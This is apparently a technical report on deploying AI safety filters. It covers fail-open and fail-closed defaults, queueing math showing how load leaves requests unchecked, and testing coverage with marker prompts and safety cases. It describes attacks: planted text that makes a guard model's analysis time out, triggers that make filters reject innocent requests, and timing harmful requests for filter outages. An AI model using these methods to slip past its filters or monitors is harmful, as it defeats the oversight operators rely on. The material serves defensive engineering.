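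The second stage of the newer system is a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Combining them works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

The researchers ran the newer system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would have refused 110 times as much traffic as the whole system flagged.

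The system needs 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation of filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% of the computing power used to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is close to its false-alarm rate. Anthropic compares it with 0.38% for the first generation, a fall of 87%. The paper also reports a smaller improvement over a more recent version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of requests. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The 0.05% figure covers only these weapons, and a filter for a subject with more legitimate users, such as cybersecurity, would probably raise more false alarms.

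The gain in security is less certain than the savings. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. At the old design's rate, they would have found about four. But even if the new system were no better, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme found such jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

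## What happens when the filter is overloaded or down

When a filter is overloaded, broken or unreachable, the software that called it has to handle the request without a verdict. A fail-open service lets the request through unchecked, while a fail-closed service refuses it.

A service can also run in a degraded mode, between failing open and failing closed, with less speed or fewer features. A simpler backup filter can take over, requests can wait in a queue until the main filter recovers, or an agent can go read-only, able to look things up but not change anything. But a backup filter can fail too, and a queue can fill up, so the operator still has to decide whether the service then fails open or closed.

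A refusal caused by an outage is not a flag, because no filter has checked the content. Mend's *Error handling*, which documents a filter library, distinguishes execution errors from safety violations. A service that confused the two could suspend innocent customers. An airline sending a million requests a day would collect 50 such "flags" in about four seconds of an outage.

### What vendors' filters do by default

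Azure's filter fails open, meaning that if it is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. Microsoft's documentation described this behavior in November 2025 and kept the same wording in April 2026. The response arrives with status code 200, which normally means success, and the answer looks like any other. The only sign that filtering was skipped is an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". In the documentation's example, the field containing this object was named content_filter_result in November and content_filter_results in April, so developers should test which name their version returns.

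Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. If the airline's application did so and withheld any unfiltered answer, the airline's service would fail closed even though Microsoft's filter fails open.

The default for Google's Model Armor depends on how the operator connects it. The table draws on Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* and *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, and on documentation from two gateway makers, LiteLLM (*Google Cloud Model Armor*) and TrueFoundry.

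| Where Model Armor is connected | Default when it returns an error |
|---|---|
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Continues without screening |
| Discovery Engine API | Refuses the request |
| LiteLLM's gateway | Refuses the request |
| TrueFoundry's gateway | Ignores the error and continues |

The agent platform skips Model Armor when Model Armor has an internal error, when it is temporarily unreachable, or when Google doesn't offer it in the region that handles the request. In such a region, Model Armor screens no requests even when there is no outage. If Model Armor is available in the region but the customer's template (the filter settings) is missing, the request fails instead.

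Quota errors can occur even when the filter and the model are both working normally. Google Cloud limits how many requests per minute each project can send to Model Armor, and this quota is separate from the model's. A customer who arranges for twice as much model traffic has to raise the filter's quota too, or the filter will start returning errors. In blocking mode, the agent platform still reports quota and permission errors, presumably by returning an error instead of an answer.

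LiteLLM's default also blocks documents that Model Armor can't scan, including those above its 4 MB limit, which closes one of the gaps described in the previous section. However, the same setting controls what happens during outages, so an operator who changes it to keep serving customers during an outage also lets oversized documents through unscanned at all times. A narrower setting exempts only attachments that arrive as links and still blocks requests when real errors occur.

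Another filter that works with LiteLLM, made by Fiddler, has separate settings for outages and timeouts. According to Fiddler, the defaults refuse requests if the filter is unreachable but allow them if a check inside the filter times out. An operator who sees "fail_closed" in the first setting might assume it covers both. Overload tends to cause timeouts, so this operator's service would probably fail open when traffic is heaviest.

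### How load leads to skipped checks

A filter can miss requests without breaking down. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and a single filter checks them one at a time, in order, at an average rate of μ per second. If the checking times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few are long, this is the M/M/1 model from queueing theory.

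Over time, the chance of finding n requests in the system settles at (1 − λ/μ)·(λ/μ)^n, so each extra request is less likely by a factor of λ/μ. A newcomer who finds n requests has to wait for n + 1 checks, including its own. Because of the pattern in n, each check that finishes has the same chance, 1 − λ/μ, of being the newcomer's. The filter finishes μ checks per second while it is busy, so the newcomer gets its verdict at a rate of μ·(1 − λ/μ) = μ − λ, and

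chance of no verdict within t seconds = e^(−(μ−λ)t)

This time includes both the wait and the check itself. With a capacity of μ = 100 per second and a timeout of 0.3 seconds, the results are:

| Requests per second | Average time to a verdict | No verdict within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 s | 0.25% |
| 90 | 0.10 s | 5% |
| 95 | 0.20 s | 22% |
| 98 | 0.50 s | 55% |

Traffic rises by less than a quarter between the first row and the last, but the share of requests that get no verdict rises more than two hundredfold. If the service fails open and the filter misses 1% of what it checks, the unblocked share rises from 1.25% at 80 requests per second to 55.3% at 98, according to the coverage formula. If the service fails closed, it turns away 55% of innocent customers at the higher rate.

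Unlike in the model, real filters often run many checks at once, which shortens the wait, and traffic arrives in bursts, which lengthens it. The model also assumes that a request stays in the queue after it has timed out. If the filter drops expired requests, it has more time for the others, and the real share is lower than in the table.

Dropping expired requests matters most when traffic exceeds the filter's capacity. If the filter can check 100 requests per second and receives 120, at least a sixth must go unchecked. But if it works through the whole queue in order, the queue grows until every request expires before its turn, and the filter then spends all its time on verdicts that nobody is waiting for.

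Failing closed can make an overload worse because people who are refused try again. At 98 requests per second, about 54 per second time out. If only one in ten of those is retried, traffic rises to 103 requests per second, which is more than the filter can handle.

Adding capacity helps more than lengthening the timeout. At 98 requests per second and a capacity of 100 checks per second, raising the timeout from 0.3 seconds to 1 second still leaves 13.5% of requests without a verdict. Raising capacity to 120 checks per second while keeping the 0.3-second timeout leaves 0.14%.

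### Planted text that slows an agent's filter

An attacker can overload a filter by sending more requests or by making each check take longer. Some agents are vulnerable to the second method because their filter is a language model that writes an analysis before giving its verdict, and the agent can't act until the analysis is finished.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, showed that when an agent reads a web page or file, text planted there can make the filter's analysis much longer. The attacker doesn't need an account with the service or send requests to it, so per-user limits don't stop the attack.

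The researchers developed the text against one open model and used it unchanged on others. Across eight models, the filters wrote 13 to 63 times as much as they did for harmless text of the same length. The paper says the text transferred to all eight, but one of them is the model used for development, which leaves seven. Three small commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, two of them from 2024, wrote about 16 to 28 times as much. Six older methods of making language models write too much increased output by at most 20% on the one filter where the researchers compared them.

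The team then tested four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Measure | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | Time per check | 27.6× | 131× |
| Group of agents, text in their messages | Time per check | 8× | 148× |
| Coding agent, most effective placement | Reasoning tokens | 25.9× | 36.3× |
| Desktop agent | Time per action | 14.4× | not reported |

The 148× figure comes from a single check that took over 12 minutes, and the average for the same route was 8×. Results for groups of agents also varied by subject, from 12.3 times the tokens in healthcare to 1.3 times in law.

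The desktop result is weaker than it looks because the researchers had to force the filter to keep writing. It normally gives a brief analysis and stops. An outsider couldn't do this under the paper's assumptions, which rule out changing how the filter runs. The result suggests that filters trained to answer briefly are fairly resistant.

Agents that share a filter can also slow one another down. In one test, four worker agents used the same filter in turn. A check on one agent's poisoned document delayed the others by 113 to 146 seconds, and the group completed 23% less work.

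In the queue example, very little planted text would be enough to push the filter to its limit. Suppose one check in 250 takes 63 times as long as usual. The average check then takes 1 + 62/250 ≈ 1.25 times as long, and capacity falls from 100 checks per second to about 80, so a filter that easily handled 80 requests per second now has no spare capacity.

### Why a token budget is only a partial fix

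An operator can cap the length of each analysis or set a timeout. If either limit cuts off an analysis before the verdict, the service has to fail open or closed. Zhou and colleagues tested both policies with a 30-second timeout on ten shopping tasks.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Filter tokens per task | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second timeout | 4 of 10 | 31,203 | 5 |
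| Attack, timeout allows the action | 6 of 10 | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, timeout blocks the action | 3 of 10 | 5,644 | 34 |

When the service allowed actions after the filter timed out, the agent entered payment details and completed a purchase in 11 steps, and the filter had timed out on 10 of them. When the service blocked actions after a timeout, it refused 34 of 55.

The agent completed 6 of 10 tasks with the filter bypassed and 5 of 10 in normal use. The researchers suggest that the filter had been blocking legitimate actions, but with ten tasks, a difference of one could easily be chance. It is also unclear why the average step in the blocking condition took 57.5 seconds despite the 30-second timeout.

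The user had requested the purchase, so this test shows that checks were skipped, but not that a harmful action got through. The paper does report that, in the group test, a filter under attack passed malicious content it would normally block, but it gives no rate.

A budget protects other users from a poisoned request. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the timeout reduced the filter's token use by 82–92%. In the queue example, stopping each check at five times its normal length would keep capacity at about 98 per second instead of 80. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a budget only shifts the problem, which is true for the poisoned request because it gets no proper verdict with or without a budget.

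Two other remedies did badly. A classifier that looks for planted instructions gave the text a score below 0.001, which means it looked harmless. The team also reports that more capable models write longer analyses because they follow the planted text more faithfully, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the web test, the team tried one text on three models, and the time per check rose 27.6-fold for GPT-4o-mini but only 6.9-fold for DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning.

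Switching to a classifier when the budget runs out is a more promising approach, though the paper doesn't test it. A classifier that reads a text once and returns a score takes a predictable amount of time regardless of the text's content. It may be less accurate on complicated actions, but it still returns a verdict.

### Blocking legitimate users with false alarms

An attacker can also deny people service while the filter is running normally. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao added a short piece of text to users' harmless requests so that the filter would reject them. About 30 characters were enough to block over 97% of requests on Llama Guard 3, then the newest version of Meta's open filter. That version was easier to trigger than the first, perhaps because developers had worked harder on catching harmful content than on avoiding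 false alarms.

The attacker first had to get the text into the victim's requests, for instance by tampering with a settings file on the victim's computer. Someone with that much access can often do worse things. The text also transferred poorly to a different kind of model. It caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of requests, but GPT-4o to block only 0.7%. Even attacks developed by querying GPT-4o directly got less than 16% of requests blocked. Both defences the researchers tried weakened the filter, which then caught under 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

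These filters are now old, and the study is mainly of historical interest. A later attack by Zhou and colleagues doesn't need access to the victim's computer, because agents fetch text from strangers as part of their work. The attack mostly aims to delay the verdict, but it also caused false alarms. After reading some of the planted text, a coding agent that had rated none of its actions as high-risk began to rate harmless ones as high-risk. An operator can't solve this by failing open, because that only lets actions through when the filter returns no verdict.

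### The case for failing open

People who favour failing open can argue that outages are rare, that attackers can't cause them, and that most unchecked traffic is harmless. If so, failing open lets a few harmful requests through, while failing closed blocks every customer.

Overload can leave more requests unchecked than complete outages, which may well be rare. A filter that is down 0.1% of the time is missing for about 43 minutes a month. Suppose instead that the filter in the queue example never goes down, but gets 98 requests per second for one hour a day and 80 for the rest. About 3% of the day's requests then go unchecked, and a report on the filter's uptime would show no problem. Google Cloud says its agent platform can "occasionally" expose unscreened content, but gives no rate.

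Zhou and colleagues' results show that attackers can cause outages in filters that write long analyses. Attackers may also be able to overload a small operator's filter by volume alone, since 18 extra requests per second are enough to move it from the first row of the queue table to the last. A large provider's filter is much harder to overload this way.

Attackers can also benefit from failures they didn't cause. If 0.25% of requests go unchecked at random, someone who sends 1,000 harmful requests has a 92% chance that at least one goes unchecked. The filter would flag most of the others, so account enforcement might stop the attempt early. But timeouts cluster in busy periods, and a customer with direct access to Azure can tell from the error object when the filter was skipped. That customer could test the filter with harmless requests, which draw no flags, and send harmful ones only when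 it appears to be down.

Whether to refuse unchecked requests depends on how many are harmful and how much damage each can do. It isn't enough that most of them are harmless, because most checked requests are harmless too, and the filter is still worth running. With the values from the earlier fallback example, refusing makes sense once there is more than one harmful request for every 200 innocent ones. If an outage affects 100,000 innocent requests and 100 harmful ones, failing open is clearly better. But an attacker who noticed the outage could use a script to send another 400 harmful requests within minutes, which would bring the service to the break-even point.

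Failing open is therefore easiest to defend for a short, accidental outage at a service where one unchecked answer can't do much damage.

### The case for failing closed

Penserai's *LLM guardrails* documents an open-source tool that checks automated actions and fails closed by default, meaning it blocks any action it can't check. According to the documentation, operators who chose to turn on a safety check would expect this. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes the same default for another filter.

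This is a good reason for a default, because an operator who hasn't thought about outages gets the behaviour they probably expected. But it doesn't show that failing closed does the least harm, which also depends on whether refusals are harmless and whether attackers gain anything from them.

Refusals do little harm if the user can wait or get help elsewhere, but a lot if the user needs an answer at once or if refused users turn to a service with no filter.

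Failing closed protects against attackers who want forbidden output, but it helps those who want to disrupt the service. Someone trying to stop a rival's agents, for example, would gain from the service blocking 34 of 55 actions.

Still, Saltzer and Schroeder's point about complaints applies here, because an operator will soon hear about refusals but not about unchecked answers. An operator who chooses to fail open needs another way to detect filter errors, such as the counter in Penserai's tool, which records each one in either mode.

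### A shopping assistant, an emergency service and an agent

A shopping assistant that only answers questions about products can reasonably fail open for a short time, provided that the model behind it reliably refuses harmful requests on its own. Turning customers away loses sales, and most unfiltered answers will be about products. If the shop uses a powerful general model that can also write malware, a backup filter is a better choice. Suppose 5% of harmful requests get no verdict from the main filter, which misses 1% of those it checks. Failing open leaves 5% + 0.95% = 5.95% of harmful requests unblocked. A crude backup that misses 20% reduces this to 1% + 0.95% = 1.95%.

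A backup filter has to be independent of whatever broke the main one. If it runs on the same machines or under the same quota, it may fail at the same time. The software also has to switch to the backup when the main filter breaks. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* lets operators send a request to a second filter when the first one "fails", but this could mean either that the content failed the check or that the filter itself broke. Operators should test this by switching off the first filter and checking whether requests reach the second.

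In an emergency service, such as a chat line for people who may have taken an overdose, a refusal could lead to someone's death. Failing closed with a generic error message is the worst option, and a queue is hardly better. Failing open is easier to justify here than in most services, because a filter for violence or self-harm content is not designed to check medical advice, so losing it may not make the advice much less reliable. The best solution is to bypass both the filter and the model by immediately transferring the person to a human and showing an emergency number stored in the application. If nobody is available, an unfiltered answer with that number is probably better than no answer.

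An agent that can change records, spend money or run code should fail closed for those actions, because most of them can wait a few minutes and many can't be undone. The airline's agent could go read-only during an outage and still show travellers available flights and pass urgent changes to staff. It should look things up only in the airline's own systems, since a request to an outside website can leak private data.

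Failing closed, which means blocking any action the filter can't check, can do harm in the middle of a task. If an airline's AI agent has cancelled a traveller's old ticket and the filter goes down before the agent can book the new one, she is left without a seat. The airline could prevent this by having the agent reserve the new seat first, or by having the filter check the cancellation and the booking together before the agent carries out either.

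## How security engineers assess the whole deployment

Different teams usually run the gateway, caches, router and filter, and each tests its own part. The filter team may know how the filter behaves in an outage without knowing that an old mobile app reaches the model by another route. A security assessment therefore has to cover the connections between the parts as well as the parts themselves. Engineers can start by drawing the data flow and marking every path to a model. For each path, they then write down what must be true for the filter to have checked the content, and test whether it is true. Finally, they assign each failure an owner and a fix.

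### From a diagram to testable claims

A data-flow diagram shows where text enters the service, which programs read or change it, where they store it and where it leaves. Engineers tend to draw it from the user's side, so it shows the routes they intended. Working backwards from the model also helps. Engineers list every key, service account and network route that can call the model, then find out what uses each one. For the airline, this might turn up the old mobile app and an overnight job that summarises complaints. A cache needs the same check because it can also send users answers.

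Each path then gets a claim, a test and an owner.

| Path | What must be true | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat, new answer | The filter gives a verdict on the whole question and the whole answer before the traveller sees any of it | Marker prompts | Chat team |
| Website chat, stored answer | The filter has checked the answer under the current policy | Replay after a policy change | Cache team |
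| Website chat, filter down | The gateway withholds the answer or uses a backup filter | Deliberate outage | Gateway team |
| Old mobile app | Its requests go through the same gateway as the website's | Marker prompts sent from the app | Mobile team |
| Overnight complaint summaries | The filter checks each email before the model reads it | Marker text in a test email | Customer service |

A claim is useful only if a test could prove it false. "The filter protects the chat" is too vague to test. The first claim in the table is better because its wording rules out known faults. "Whole" excludes a filter that stops reading after 65,536 tokens, and "before" excludes asynchronous checking.

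Engineers should also note who can put text into each path. Anyone who can email the airline can put text into the overnight job, even though the job looks internal.

Naming one owner matters most for faults in how two teams' systems interact. If a filter returns an error and the gateway then lets the request through, both teams can truthfully report that their own software worked as configured.

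### What OWASP, MITRE and NIST contribute

Engineers can use standard lists of threats to check for attacks they would otherwise forget. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes "unbounded consumption" in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. The entry covers services that let people use the model excessively, which can slow them down, run up the operator's bill or help a rival copy the model. The remedies include rate limits, timeouts, limits on input size and logging.

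OWASP also recommends that an overloaded service degrade gracefully by keeping some functions running, but it doesn't say whether the safety filter should be one of them. An operator could follow this advice and skip the filter so that the service keeps answering.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It includes jailbreaks, denial of service and running up an operator's costs, and it lists countermeasures such as guardrails and query limits. Engineers can go through the techniques for each path through the deployment and ask who could use them there. ATLAS mostly treats a guardrail as either present or absent, so the operator has to work out which paths it covers.

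NIST's attack taxonomy is useful for sorting attackers by aim. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) comes closer to requiring a coverage test, because it recommends regular checks on whether people can get around safety measures and whether security measures still work, but it gives no method for measuring coverage. None of these documents appears to set a minimum coverage or specify what a service should do when the filter gives no verdict.

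### Marker prompts

A marker prompt is a harmless text that the filter is certain to flag. Antivirus engineers have long run a similar test with the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs detect on purpose. If a filter accepts custom blocked phrases, an operator can add a meaningless one, such as "violet kettle 4471", and send it to every endpoint (an address where the service accepts requests). If the service blocks the request and logs a flag, the text reached the filter. If the model replies, the filter is not working for that endpoint.

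A filter may check text against its list of blocked phrases in a separate step from the classifier. If so, a blocked marker shows that the list works, but not that the classifier ran. Engineers can test the classifier with a second marker, such as an ordinary insult that it reliably flags.

Engineers should place the marker everywhere content can enter, including the end of the longest permitted prompt, an attached document, an image and a tool's response. Testing the output filter takes more preparation because the input filter would block any request that contains the marker. Engineers can replace the model with a stand-in that always returns the marker, then record whether any of it reaches the user before the filter blocks it. Six endpoints, five positions and streaming on or off make 60 combinations, which a script can run after every software release.

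### Matching verdicts to answers

Marker prompts can only test paths that engineers know about. Comparing the gateway's logs with those of the model's servers can reveal others. If the servers recorded more calls than the gateway forwarded, something is calling the model directly.

The most useful test is to match each answer that leaves the service, including cached ones, to its filter verdict by request number. This finds answers with no verdict, which comparing totals can miss. For example, the service might send a million answers and the filter might record a million verdicts. If the gateway retried 2,000 checks and got two verdicts for each, 2,000 other answers have no verdict.

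Each verdict should come with its time and outcome, so that engineers can find late verdicts and don't count an error as permission. A hash of the text the filter received would also show whether the service truncated the text or sent the wrong text. It would not reveal the prefix-cache collisions described earlier, because those happen after the filter has received the text.

### Load, outages and caches

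To test outages, engineers replace the filter with a stand-in that fails in a chosen way. It might refuse connections, report an exhausted quota, answer too late or return a verdict that the gateway can't read. Each failure needs its own test, since some products fail closed for one and open for another. The engineers record what the user receives and whether the log shows the missing verdict. They should run these tests on a copy of the service, because a live service that fails open would leave real users' requests unchecked.

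A load test raises traffic in steps to well above the expected peak. If 1% of the test requests contain markers, the share of those requests that get an answer directly measures how often the service skips the filter. The test requests should be as long as real ones, because short prompts make a filter look faster than it is. The test should also continue after the load falls, to see how long the filter takes to clear its backlog. Starting new copies of the model during the test shows whether they accept requests before their filter is ready.

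Engineers test cache isolation with two accounts. One account asks a question whose answer contains a random code, and the other then asks the same question. If the second account receives the code, the two share a semantic cache. If the operator intends them to share it, the next test uses pairs of questions that look alike but need different answers, such as the two about warfarin. For a prefix cache, engineers can check how many cached tokens the service reports and repeat the timing test that Gu and colleagues used on commercial providers.

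After a policy change, engineers run all the cached answers through the new filter to count the ones it would block. They then send the matching questions through the normal route to see which of those answers users would still receive. A service that checks answers after retrieval could have many forbidden entries in its cache and return none of them.

### What 3,000 clean requests prove

Suppose engineers pick 3,000 requests at random and find that the filter checked every one. If the true share of skipped checks is s, the chance of such a clean sample is

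(1 − s)^3000

If the skip rate s is 0.1%, the probability of seeing no skips in 3,000 requests is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A higher skip rate would make that result even less likely, so engineers who see no skips can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For any large sample of n requests with no skips, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single skip in 3,000 requests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

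The limit applies to the average over all traffic. Suppose an old endpoint handles one request in 10,000 and never uses the filter. A sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance (0.9999^3000) of including none from that endpoint. The engineers would then probably report a clean result, though an attacker who knows about the endpoint could use it every time.

Engineers therefore have to test each path separately. A path that always skips the filter fails on the first marker prompt, but one that skips it occasionally takes far more prompts to detect. To show with 95% confidence that all of 20 paths have skip rates below 0.1%, engineers need about 6,000 clean requests on each, or 120,000 in total. A single path would need only about 3,000, but testing 20 paths gives 20 chances of a misleading result.

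The timing of the sample matters too. A filter that is down for 43 minutes once a month skips 0.1% of checks on average, if traffic is steady. A sample taken on one random day has a 29 in 30 chance of missing the outage, while a sample from the day of the outage would show about 3% of checks skipped. A sample spread over several weeks is more informative than one of the same size from a single day.

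### Jailbreaks against the full pipeline

Coverage tests don't show whether a filter recognises a real attack. Xin and colleagues tested this in a December 2025 study, using filters on both questions and answers. They combined existing test sets to get 417 distinct harmful prompts in ten categories, and paired each with an innocent prompt on the same subject. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a prompt about the history of bomb technology. They tried ten jailbreak techniques on seven models, though not every technique on every model, and ran six filters on the results.

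The table gives their figures for GPT-4o, where they report eight techniques. The two middle columns come from a separate test on plain prompts.

| Filter | Jailbreak attempts that passed both checks, by technique | Plain harmful prompts caught | Innocent prompts flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 23–50% | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 3–48% | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
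| PromptGuard | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 0–63% | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 3–100% | 97% | 12% | 41 |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 0–4% | 99% | 14% | 7.2 |

(The PromptGuard figure leaves out one reported value of 29%, which can't be right because the filter had flagged 99% of the same prompts as questions.)

PromptGuard blocked every jailbreak but also flagged every innocent prompt, so its result doesn't show that it can tell them apart. The best evidence for filters comes from o3, which let through at most 4% of attempts with any technique. It is too slow for most live chats, and the researchers suggest using it for high-stakes applications and audits. Its false-alarm rate was 14%, but would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic because the innocent prompts in the test were deliberately similar to harmful ones.

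The researchers conclude that testing the model alone probably overstates the danger, by an amount that depends on the filter and the technique. One technique got harmful answers from GPT-4o alone in 76% of attempts, but only 3% of its attempts passed both of Llama Guard's checks, so at most 3% could have succeeded against the model and filter together.

For another technique, the figures were 54% and 48%. The pass rate includes attempts that the model refused or answered harmlessly, so these figures show only that between 2% and 48% of attempts would have succeeded. An operator using Llama Guard could not tell from that range whether the filter had nearly solved the problem or hardly helped.

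The researchers also used techniques designed to fool models and did not adapt them to the filters. Their query budget was too small for large numbers of attempts, so the study provides little evidence about attackers who keep trying. More recently, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reported that the safeguards of two frontier models held under identical tests, while those of two others could be broken for under $300.

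The study's pipeline has no cache that might return an old answer, no router that might pick a weaker model, and no load that might cause timeouts. The filters also checked finished answers, so the study would miss harmful text that a streaming service sends before the verdict. An operator can test for some of these faults by sending the same prompts through the live endpoints, including at busy times, and recording both the verdicts and what users would receive.

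### From test results to a safety case

Test results alone don't show whether a service is safe enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) suggests five steps for judging this. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough.

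The plan for after release is especially important for infrastructure, because one edit to a gateway's settings can open an unfiltered path overnight, while a classifier changes only when somebody retrains or replaces it. A coverage requirement should therefore set a time limit for the operator to notice a gap. For example, it could require that someone be alerted within ten minutes if any customer can reach the model without a classifier verdict.

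A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer hires experts to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then enters this estimate into a numerical model of how much that effort deters misuse, which gives a level of risk. As new attacks appear after release, the developer updates the estimate and can respond if the risk rises too far.

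A much simplified version shows how an infrastructure fault would affect such an argument. Suppose 1,000 people a year would like to misuse the assistant, and half of those remaining give up after every ten hours of work. If evading the filter takes 100 hours, about one person persists (1,000 / 2^10). If finding an unfiltered endpoint takes one hour, about 933 do (1,000 / 2^0.1). The experts' estimate may have been accurate for the filter they tested, but attackers could avoid that filter by using the unfiltered endpoint.

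So the estimate supports the safety case only together with evidence that every path goes through the same safeguards. Matched verdicts and marker tests can provide that evidence. A rising share of missing verdicts should prompt the same review as a new jailbreak. The airline can't rely on its model provider's safety case alone, because the provider doesn't know about the airline's cache.

### Anthropic's severity scale

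When tests find several faults, engineers have to decide which to fix first. After the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic argued that developers and governments needed a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

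Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with other known weaknesses, but they may not lower it. If capability gain scores zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

Suppose a provider forgets to switch off an old endpoint that sends requests to its most capable model without running them through the cybersecurity filter, and its public documentation still lists the address.

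| Axis | What it measures | Forgotten endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | High, if the model can build exploits that other available models can't and doesn't refuse by itself |
| Breadth | How many different tasks, targets or types of attack it works on | Highest, because the filter is missing for all of them |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | High, because no special prompting is needed to pass the filter |
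| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn of it | Highest, because the address is public |

The total would be near the maximum, so the fault would probably rate as critical. That seems right, since the endpoint would be as useful to attackers as a jailbreak that got past the filter on every request.

This score depends mostly on the model behind the endpoint, not on the fault. If the same endpoint led to a small model that anyone can download, the capability gain would be zero and the fault would be CJS-0. The score can also change over time while the fault stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Upgrading the model behind an unfiltered path makes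 an old fault more serious, so the fault needs a new score after each upgrade.

Intermittent faults are also hard to score. If a filter fails open on one request in 400, getting past it takes many attempts, which Anthropic treats as a reason for a low score on ease. But a script can make those attempts with almost no human effort, which is a reason for a high score.

The CJS scale is least suited to faults that harm other users, because it was designed for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Someone who poisons a semantic cache or reads another customer's prompt may gain no new ability to attack computers. The fault would then score CJS-0, even if thousands of people received dangerous advice. An operator who ranked all faults by this scale would put some of the worst ones last.

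Reporting channels can also separate the two kinds of problem. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its filters on biological questions, but refers misconfigurations and other technical vulnerabilities to a separate disclosure policy. A researcher who found an unfiltered endpoint might not know which of the two applied.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a newer scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November 2026. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum invited comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores jailbreaks from zero to three on four axes similar to those of the earlier scale, and the Forum advises against relying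 on it before the comments are in. A fault that scores zero may still be harmful, and the Forum says ordinary practices, including the standard ratings for software vulnerabilities, should deal with it. This is sensible for most infrastructure faults, although those ratings can understate a flaw in software that runs a filter, as with the low score for vLLM's hash collisions.

### A review of an invented service

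A hypothetical home-improvement store has an assistant that answers 200,000 questions a day. A semantic cache answers 20% of them. The rest go through a safety filter that checks each question but lets it through if the check times out. A cost router then sends 70% of those questions to a small model and 30% to a large one. There is no output filter, and the cache automatically stores every new answer.

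The engineers draw the data flow and run the tests. They replay the cache and find eight stored answers that explain how to repair gas boilers, advice the store stopped allowing last week. About 150 customers a day still receive these answers. Using a test account, the engineers plant an answer that another account then receives. They also match verdicts to requests and find that the filter gives no verdict on 5,000 of the 10,000 questions it should check in the busiest hour, but almost never fails at other times. The small model answers 10% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the large one.

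| Priority | Fault | Reach | What it takes | Repair and cost | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cache returns withdrawn gas advice | 150 customers a day | Nothing, it happens in normal use | Delete eight entries today, then label entries with the policy version (three days' work) | Cache team |
| 2 | Strangers can plant answers | Everyone who asks a similar question | Some skill, few requests | Store only answers that staff have approved (6% more work for the models) | Customer service |
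| 3 | Filter fails open in the busiest hour | 5,000 unchecked questions a day | Sending requests at the right time | Double the filter's capacity in that hour (a monthly bill) | Platform team |
| 4 | Small model refuses too little | Harmful requests that pass the filter | Nothing, though steering the router makes it worse | Replace and retest the model (higher cost on 70% of routed questions) | Model team |

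Limiting the cache to approved answers guards against planted ones and adds little load to the models, because a few common questions account for most cache hits. Suppose 300 approved answers provide 30,000 of the 40,000 daily hits. The models then handle the other 10,000 questions, which raises their daily load from 160,000 to 170,000, or about 6%.

To compare the last two faults, suppose 200 harmful questions reach the filter each day, and five of them arrive while it is skipping checks. The filter misses 1% of the other 195, or about two, so about seven get through in total. With the router's usual mixture of models, 7.3% of those are answered, or about one harmful answer every two days.

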